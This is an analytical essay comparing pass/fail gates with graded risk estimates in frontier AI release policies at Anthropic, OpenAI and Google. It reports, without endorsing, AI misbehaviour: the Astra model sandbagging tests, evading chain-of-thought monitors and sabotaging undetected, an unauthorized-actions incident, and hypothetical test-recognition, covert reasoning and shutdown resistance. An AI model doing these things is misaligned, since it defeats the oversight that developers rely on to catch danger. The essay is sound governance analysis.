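# Binary pass/fail gates and graded risk scores in AI release decisions

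## What a release decision is, and two ways of making it

After an AI company trains a new model, its leaders have to decide whether to let other people use it. For the most capable models, called frontier models, this release decision depends largely on severe risks. Someone might use the model to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or the model might pursue aims its developers never intended, which is called misalignment.

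A company can decide whether to release a model in two broad ways. It can use a gate, a rule set before testing that specifies a threshold and what the company will do if the result falls on either side of it. Or it can make a graded risk estimate, which states how large the risk is in numbers or in graded words such as "low" and "very low", and weigh that risk against the benefits of release.

The companies' written policies began with gates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy that September. If a model reached a named level of capability, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place, and it would pause if it could not. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write policies of their own. By December 2025 twelve companies had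 published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the promise to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, and that the burdensome requirements attached to thresholds had given it a reason not to declare them crossed. It now publishes Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models and give its reasons for going ahead.

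### Who decides, when, and on what evidence

The company's own executives make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final call. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's systems add to what other companies' systems already impose. Neither procedure gives a regulator or an outside evaluator a vote.

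Public release is the most visible of these decisions, but it comes late, and a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Thieves can steal its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and staff may already be using it to write code or run research. Developers therefore also have rules for earlier stages, which differ a good deal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, makes most protections against misuse a condition of external release only.

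| Developer | Continuing development | Use inside the company | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt at a "Critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model with "High" cyber capability | Safeguards first, for any model with a "High" capability |
| Google | Adequate security for the weights of a model that reaches a capability threshold | Acceptable remaining risk, for high-risk uses of a model that reaches a threshold for AI research | Acceptable remaining risk, for any model that reaches a threshold |
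| Anthropic | Delay as needed if Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a model past its AI research threshold and lacks a strong safety argument | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier ones | Coverage in a Risk Report, plus a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so a report and a release decision can be months apart. If the company starts using a high-risk model internally between two reports, it reviews that decision in the next report.

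The evidence starts with a threat model, a description of how a particular harm could happen: who would attempt it, what they lack today and what the AI would supply. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with roughly an undergraduate's training in science who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Testers then look for the abilities the AI would need to supply that help. They might give it a hundred laboratory biology problems and count how many it solves. The score is a proxy, since nobody can stage the real event as a test. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the AI's full ability. Google tries to give its models extra software tools and computing power during these tests, to approximate what users will later build around them.

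Safeguards need their own tests, in which testers try to talk the model past its restrictions or attack the systems that store its weights. Capability tests measure what Google calls "inherent" risk, which is what a model could contribute to without protections, while safeguard tests measure the "residual" risk that remains once protections are in place. A model with dangerous abilities may still have a low residual risk if the safeguards hold, so a capability score is enough by itself only when it is low enough to make safeguards irrelevant. Some evidence doesn't come from testing a finished model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic judged, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research.

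### What a gate fixes and what a graded estimate leaves open

A gate has four parts: a measured quantity, a cutoff to compare it with, a standard of evidence, and a fixed consequence. The standard of evidence, which is the easiest to overlook, sets how sure the company must be that a result is on the permitted side of the cutoff, and what happens when it cannot be sure.

A hypothetical developer tests its model on 100 hazardous-biology tasks. Its policy, written a year earlier, sets a cutoff of 60. If the model solves 60 or more, the company holds it back until stronger safeguards are ready. If it solves fewer, the company releases it with the usual safeguards. Under the policy, one full run by the company's own testers is enough evidence for either decision. The model solves 55 tasks, so the company releases it.

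The gate's only output is "go". A score of 12 or 59 would also have produced "go", and a score of 60 or 95 would have produced "no-go". Anyone who knows the policy and the score can work out the decision without asking the company.

Real policies seldom define all four parts so precisely. Most developers describe the dangerous capability in words, so someone has to judge whether a test score amounts to, say, "significant help" for a novice. The standard of evidence can then become hard to apply even though the rest of the rule is clear. Under its older policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed safety case once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like"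 (Anthropic, 2026). The consequence of reaching the threshold was still clear, but the company could no longer say with much confidence whether the model had reached it. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Some thresholds have no fixed consequence. Google sets "alert thresholds" some way below the capability levels it considers dangerous, to give early warning. When a model reaches one, staff analyse how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. If they find the risks acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That can be sensible, since the threshold may have been set too low. But an alert threshold is not a gate, because crossing it leads to a discussion whose outcome is open.

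A promise can also name a consequence without giving a measurement or cutoff that would trigger it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An outsider could not tell from this statement when that point had come.

A graded risk estimate of the invented model would include the 55 along with reasoning about the risk. The evaluators might note that the model failed mainly on the practical laboratory steps, where novices also tend to fail, and that the safeguards blocked nearly all of the testers' dangerous requests. They might conclude that release would add a "low" risk of a biological attack. This is much more informative than "go", but it leaves the decision open. Two executives who accept the whole estimate could still disagree about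 how low the risk must be, which benefits count and how much, and whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a few customers or wait.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed, and only "somewhat likely" that existing measures would prevent a catastrophe if one did. These grades don't dictate a decision, and under the RSP Anthropic has to explain separately whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

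The change of form shows in how Anthropic describes its own documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic set out to evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk.

### Where the evidence is cut in two

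The public either has access to a model or does not, so even a decision that starts from a graded estimate usually ends in a yes or a no. Intermediate outcomes are also yes-or-no decisions, but about a particular group of users, set of safeguards or period of time. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models first to selected partners, slowed the release of others and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's advisory group can ask for more evaluation or stronger protections instead of approving a deployment.

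The disagreement is about when to draw the line between evidence that permits release and evidence that blocks it, who should draw it, and whether they should commit to it beforehand. For the hypothetical model, the people who wrote the policy drew the line a year before the test, without knowing the score or what rivals would be selling by then. Without the gate, executives would draw it at the end, when they could see the score, the safeguards, the likely revenue and the rivals' products. They would know far more than the policy writers did, including which decision suited the company.

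The policies now in force mix the two, in different places. Google's policy works as a gate only when a model reaches none of the capability thresholds, in which case Google deems its risk acceptable and development and release can go ahead. If the model does reach one, people have to judge whether the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and they may take into account what other publicly available models can already do. Google concedes that such assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's rule for "High" capabilities is much the same. The company fixes the threshold in advance, then judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

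Anthropic's fixed rules now govern how the decision is made. Executives judge whether the risk is worth taking, but the policy requires certain checks on them. For instance, if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the Risk Report omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

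The argument for cutting early is that outsiders can predict the decision and check it. Existing policies do little to make this possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies before Anthropic rewrote its own, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Publishing an if-then policy had not been enough to give most of these companies a working gate.

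Anthropic argues for drawing the line late because nobody can yet specify it properly. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then suffice. It asks instead for a strong argument for safety, and admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. This is a fair objection to setting precise tests in advance, since they go out of date quickly. It is a weaker reason for not committing to a consequence, because a company can say what it will do if it fails to make a strong argument without knowing what the argument will contain.

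A company can also stop without a gate. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will judge for itself when it has waited long enough, and outsiders have no stated threshold to hold it to.

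Amodei announced a fixed rule at the same time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors. An evaluator with access to the dates could check whether the company follows the rule, although the company still decides which models advance the frontier. The rule is not quite a gate because, as Lotz describes it, the wait does not depend on what testers find during those two weeks.

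## What the line is drawn through: capability, risk or computing power

The hypothetical developer in the previous section drew its line at 60 biology tasks out of 100, as a proxy for the risk that someone will use the model to kill people. Every gate involves a similar compromise, because the quantities that are easy to measure are only indirectly related to the harm. Companies and lawmakers have chosen different proxies, and many policies use more than one.

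| Threshold | What someone has to measure | What separates it from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | How capable the model turns out to be, who misuses it and how well society can defend itself |
| Capability | What the model can do when testers draw out its full ability | Who misuses it and how well society can defend itself |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Only errors in the estimate |
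| Risk after safeguards | Probability and severity of harm while people try to defeat the safeguards | Only errors in the estimate, including errors about the safeguards |

### Computing power and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can count them and forecast the total before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

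A model over that line may be harmless. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training than before. A fixed compute line would miss some of those models.

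OpenAI's own release rule does not depend on compute. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets Californian and European law, and the legal compute thresholds help determine which models that document has to cover.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Testers can look for this ability directly, which brings the measurement much closer to the harm. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a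 model have no access to it.

Capability thresholds also leave out harms that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can build tests that closely reflect the potential for severe harm. For now, it places models' ability to copy themselves and resist shutdown in a "research" category, without thresholds of their own. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway elections, it relies mainly on monitoring after release because it doubts that testing beforehand is the best way to deal with the problem.

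### Risk as a formula

A risk threshold sets a severity of harm, S, and the highest acceptable probability of harm that bad, p:

P(harm of at least S in a year) ≤ p

If S is 1,000 deaths and p is one in a million, the developer may release the model only if the chance that it causes 1,000 or more deaths within a year is at most one in a million.

Some other industries work this way. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the usual British rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

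Someone still has to decide what period the formula covers and whether each type of risk gets its own limit. A one-year limit fits a company's budget cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, in which case much of the risk from a release would fall outside the limit. US regulators used to set three limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that allowed a risk of p for each of biological, chemical and cyber attacks would be accepting roughly 3p in total.

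There is also no standard value of p. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

Terrorists might also attempt a biological attack without any help from AI. For risks like this, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the marginal risk:

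P(harm of at least S in a year, with the model) − P(harm of at least S in a year, without it) ≤ m

They want the difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is hard to decide what the world "without it" contains. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack was 1.0% before AI, existing models have raised it to 1.4%, and a new model would raise it to 1.5%. If m, the limit on added risk, is 0.2 percentage points, the new model passes when compared with today's world, because it adds only 0.1, but fails when compared with the world before AI, because the total rise since then would be 0.5. If every developer compares its model with today's world, ten such releases would each pass and would together add a full percentage point.

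Counting rivals' future models in the baseline would be even worse because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, each company could then justify being reckless by predicting that its rivals will be reckless too.

Some current policies fix the baseline at a past date so that it doesn't rise as newer AI becomes available. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against as fewer people work without newer AI.

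### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known risk threshold. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers could be held to a similar threshold.

Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of data on AI failures the main argument against relying on risk thresholds today. With few past incidents to count, estimates have to come from models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack.

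Counting crashes alone could not establish such a low rate. Even with no failures, it would take about three billion flight-hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion. An engineer can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the combined rate is once in ten billion hours. Tests and service records can provide the rate for each part, but the engineer also needs good reason to think that the parts fail independently.

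An AI developer could try to do the same for an attack by estimating how many people will attempt one, how many of them will get past the safeguards, and how many of those will then make and release a weapon. Koessler and colleagues suggest something like this, with separate assessors for separate steps, partly to make it harder for a company to arrive at the total it wants. But most of these steps have no service records, and the steps are not independent. A person skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better in the laboratory, and once somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, everyone else can use it.

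Experience after release would correct a bad estimate only slowly. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 per year, there would still be a 97% chance of three years without one. At 1 in 10,000 per year, that chance would be 99.97%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of whether a developer had met a limit of 1 in 10,000 or exceeded it a hundredfold.

Aviation may also be a poor guide to how much AI risk to accept. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation because aviation had good statistics and a good safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

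The objection is enough to reject a one-in-a-billion rule for AI, at least for now, because nobody could show whether a company had complied. The question of acceptable risk remains, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has worked out what that level is.

### Using risk to set the capability line

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern the harm itself, but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a threat model, which they call a risk model, to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies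 on when it decides about a particular AI model.

In a hypothetical example, a company will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a novice using its model carries out a mass-casualty attack. It believes that 20 novices a year will try, and that each would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of success if the model gave no useful help. The combined chance is 1 in 5,000 per year, so the company can tolerate a model that makes each attempt up to five times as likely to succeed. That fivefold increase is its capability threshold, and testers can look for evidence of it by comparing novices with and without the model.

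The same example shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If 100 novices try each year, the risk is already at the company's limit before the model has helped anyone, and nobody knows the number of attackers to within a factor of five.

They still see several advantages in writing down the acceptable risk. It stops a company from seeing the result first and then deciding that it is acceptable. It lets the company treat different dangers consistently, whereas capability thresholds set by intuition might allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological attacks. It also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, because it does not prescribe any. But a company with a limit to meet has a reason to produce low risk estimates, and choosing the limit involves contested judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations.

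Koessler and colleagues' proposal is sensible but weaker than it may look. They explicitly allow a company to keep a capability threshold even if it is estimated to permit more risk than the company meant to accept. The company might do this because the ability is very useful or because it distrusts the estimate. The procedure still gives outsiders a stated level of acceptable risk, so they can see when a company decides to exceed it.

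OpenAI publishes two values for S but none for p. In its Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its governance framework, written to satisfy the law, the definition includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet both documents describe the dangerous levels of biological capability in almost the same words. One capability threshold seems unlikely to be right for both levels of harm, so the wording probably did not come from the kind of calculation that Koessler and colleagues describe.

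### The wordings now in force

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for new or more autonomous threats. The table gives these thresholds as they appear in Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
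| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
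| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace the scarce specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, from design to dissemination | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a regulated or new one without human help | No stated baseline |

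These thresholds differ in what they cover, despite their similarities. Anthropic's threshold for novices requires that they be able to deploy the weapon, while OpenAI's requires only that they be able to create it. A model that could produce a known, regulated pathogen by controlling laboratory equipment would meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but that alone would not meet Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. A model that could do the work of a world-leading specialist for a team of recent graduates might reach Anthropic's threshold first, because OpenAI's wording assumes that the user is already an expert.

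Anthropic defines some of its terms in footnotes. For new weapons, a catastrophe means one comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it was worried about.

A threshold with a number in it can be much clearer but still hard to use. OpenAI considers AI self-improvement "Critical" if a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. (Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also refers to a measured pace of progress.) OpenAI calls its measure a lagging indicator, because it can be confirmed only after several months of very fast progress. Its leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would give earlier warning but is much harder to define.

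Once a model has reached a capability threshold, the decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. This is a marginal risk threshold stated in words, with "significantly" in place of m. For new weapons, the argument has to hold even for well-funded groups, and would probably require security at roughly the fourth level defined by the research organisation RAND.

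These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. For new weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat, which is much less than it recommends.

### Words that need a decision first

Even a well-run trial may not settle whether a model can "significantly help" a novice. Suppose 2 out of 50 novices complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary tools, and 6 out of 50 complete it with the model. The success rate has tripled, but 44 of the 50 still failed. The answer also depends on whether this procedure is what stops real attackers, and on how many attackers there are. A risk model would at least give the testers a figure to compare the result with. Without one, two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the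 same trial requires the company to act.

OpenAI does use numerical cutoffs at an earlier stage. Under its governance framework, it runs quick tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out. If the score is high, the company considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment", because a high score cannot establish that the model has reached the threshold.

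OpenAI had to make such a judgement about Astra, its first model to reach a "Critical" threshold. For cyberattacks, a model is "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels, and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this level out. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

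By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra was over the line. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model and, in the process, found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

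This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but no test score could have settled whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI interpreted its own wording cautiously. A company that wanted to avoid the "Critical" label could have interpreted the same results the other way without obviously breaking its rule.

The label's effect on the release also depended on a judgement. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough and released the model on September 3, at first limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

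Part of OpenAI's case was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The previous model refused 59%. Astra also had other protections, including classifiers that screen for misuse and monitors that can stop a suspicious task. But OpenAI had not published what refusal rate would have been too low, so a reader cannot tell how close the decision was.

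Some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed within its authorised limits more reliably than its predecessor but was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the running reasoning that the monitors read. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. An estimate of the risk left after safeguards has to allow for such failures, which a score for the model's hacking ability does not measure.

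OpenAI expects to change the rule. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published between its first warning about Astra and the release, says the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI plans for this approach to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release.

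## How graded risk estimates are made

Before OpenAI released Astra, it had to judge how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. No test measures this directly, so developers have to build the estimate from smaller judgements. One method is quantitative risk modelling, which splits a threat into stages, gives each stage a probability and calculates a total. Developers can also make a written argument, defending a series of claims that together support a grade such as "low". Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly use written arguments, although the August 2026 report also includes a calculation.

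### Splitting a threat into stages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the numerical method. Modellers choose a scenario, such as criminals breaking into companies' networks to steal data, and split it into four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance of success at each tactic the attack requires, and the damage a successful attack does. As a baseline, they estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they estimate how an AI with a given level of ability would change the quantities.

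Suppose 50 criminal groups each try four times a year. To succeed, a group has to enter the network (a 50% chance), find its way through a large codebase to the valuable data (20%) and get the data out (40%). The chance of doing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%, so about 8 of the 200 attempts succeed. If each success causes a $2 million loss, the baseline loss is $16 million a year. An AI that raises the chance at the codebase stage from 20% to 50% increases the annual loss to $40 million. An AI that raises the chance of entry by the same 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%, increases it to only about $26 million.

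Test scores alone would not show this difference. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that evaluations measure abilities separately from their consequences, and that a risk model can show which stage holds attackers back. The paper gives moving through a large codebase as an example of such a bottleneck.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a method for estimating financial losses from an AI agent's test score. The score is the hardest benchmark task that the agent can complete in a single attempt. Experts estimate how likely attackers with such an agent would be to succeed at each tactic, given that they had succeeded at the previous one. This condition partly accounts for the dependence between stages of an attack. The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked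 quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. For a given score, the network produces a range of possible yearly losses.

The modellers also estimate the losses if attackers had an AI that reached the top of the benchmark. A much stronger AI would get the same estimate, because the network can't distinguish between AIs beyond that point. Cyber tests are already reaching this limit, as Astra's perfect score on one of them showed.

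The network should also include defences. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a network for phishing in which the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on both the AI's command of language and the company's email filter. It is only an illustration, and researchers would still have to estimate the probabilities and test them.

Most of those probabilities come from expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. In a Delphi study, a common form of elicitation, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Consulting experts is slow and expensive, so the cyber modellers used human experts for one of their risk models and had language models simulate experts for the rest. Simulation makes it possible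 to cover many scenarios, but simulated experts with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also treats the chance of success as the product of the chances at each stage, but notes that cyber experts can check their judgements against decades of records of breaches and software flaws. Biologists have no comparable record of attacks, so expert panels supply most of the estimates of how much AI helps. A good panel would need biologists, people who work in biodefence and people who know how weapons programmes work.

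A large panel doesn't make up for the wrong kind of expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 people, accepted anyone with two years in a relevant AI job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. A panel chosen this way is reasonable for ranking 24 broad kinds of risk but would be poorly suited to estimating whether a novice could grow a pathogen.

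### Multiplying three uncertain numbers

Anthropic's August report estimates the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons stage by stage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the figures: the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, within a decade.

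| Stage | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is used | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten such groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, even though none of the three ranges used to calculate it looks absurdly wide.

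A gap this large can change what a company ought to do. Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If a 1% chance means $200 billion, the two ends of the range mean expected damage of about $100 million and $40 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $1 billion a year would be worth buying at the high end but not at the low end.

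Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated, because an estimate that is too low at one stage may be offset by one that is too high at another. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each stage, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each of Anthropic's ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and values near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale are the most likely, then 90% of the results for ten groups would fall between about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 170. The high end of that range is 34 times the low end, compared with 400 times when the ends are multiplied. The middle result is 1 in 1,000.

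This improvement disappears if the errors are correlated. An expert who underestimates how determined attackers are may also underestimate how skilled they are, and if that happens at every stage, the range is 400-fold again. Even with the same three ranges, the average rises from about 1 in 560 when the errors are unrelated to 1 in 190 when they are correlated, because it depends heavily on the worst cases. A modeller who reports only "1 in 1,000" leaves out most of the information a decision-maker needs.

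The objection of false precision is fair when an estimate is a single figure. It applies less to a published set of stages and ranges, because critics can dispute a particular part. Thezvi thinks 5% to 20% is far too low for the chance that a finished weapon gets used, and that large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. Anyone who agrees about the chance of use can double that stage, which doubles the total. Thezvi's point about states is more damaging, because it means the chance of an attempt depends on the chance of success, and the ranges need to reflect that.

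### The same sum in words

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Risk Report must cover each of the policy's main threats. For each threat, Anthropic must give evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether a model has crossed the relevant thresholds, assess the overall risk, and review safeguards that changed or failed since the previous report.

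Anthropic's experts write the draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. At least 200 employees get the unredacted final version, and the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to explain it briefly.

The misalignment section of the August report is the most formal part. According to thezvi's account, it defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It then adds up three kinds of misalignment, and breaks each one down in the same way:

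expected harm = (chance that it exists) × (harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

This has the same form as the weapons calculation, except that Anthropic fills it in with words.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and confined to particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
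| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs in so many situations that testers would expect to see it. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment confined to particular situations, which testers might never try.

The estimate in each cell depends on further claims. Anthropic gives four reasons for considering pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Having four reasons adds less confidence if the same problem could undermine them all. For example, if the current models could recognise tests and behave well only during them, earlier models may have done the same, which would weaken both the test results and the evidence from experience.

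Anthropic's report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as planning something harmful without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence comes partly from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing down their steps and at hiding their actions.

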